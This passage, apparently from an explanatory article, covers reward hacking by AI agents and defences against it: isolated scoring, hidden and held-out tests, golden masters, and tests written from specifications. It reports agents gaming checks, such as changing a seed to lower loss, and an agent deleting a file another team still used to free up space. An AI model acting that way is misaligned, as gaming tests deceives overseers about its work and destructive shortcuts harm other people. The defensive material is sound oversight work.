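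Some models take deliberate shortcuts far more often than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the range for the 20 models as 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, which a test measuring only free space would not have caught.

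The lowest rate, 0.8%, is low enough to make tests much more trustworthy, but the risk still adds up over many tasks. If real tasks offered the same temptations as these scenarios and the risks were independent, an agent with that rate would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. At 8.0%, the rate for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, an agent would reach that chance in about 10 tasks.

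### Keeping the tests independent

The simplest protection is to put the tests and the scoring program where the agent can't change them. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gives agents a scoring program they can read and sometimes edit, then recalculates the score in an isolated environment with data they can't reach. If the first score is much better than the second, someone should check how the agent achieved it.

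Hidden tests are better at finding faults than at identifying cheats. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on. Hidden tests did little to improve the detection of cheating, while a language model that judged the agents' work was highly effective in clear cases. An honest mistake can also fail a hidden test, so a failure doesn't prove that the agent cheated. But a team that wants to know whether its software works needs to find honest mistakes too.

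Hidden tests also become less reliable with repeated use. If StrongDM's agents receive the results of failed scenarios and try again until the satisfaction score rises, they will gradually fit the code to those scenarios without reading them. The team would need another set of scenarios that it never uses to guide the agents. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average exaggeration, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

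It also helps if the tests' expected results come from a source other than the code's author. For a refactoring, they can come from a golden master, the saved output of the old program, as long as the team keeps it out of the agent's reach and runs the comparison itself. This works even if AI wrote the old program and nobody understands it, because the agent making the change can't influence the saved output.

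A new feature has no old outputs to test against, so a person or another model has to write the tests from the specification, preferably without seeing the code. A different model may overlook different problems, but a person still has to check that the specification describes the right goal. In autoresearch, for example, the goal was to find better ways to train a model, and lowering the loss by changing the seed didn't do that. Karpathy could prevent this by moving the seed out of the file the agent edits and using several new seeds for each comparison.
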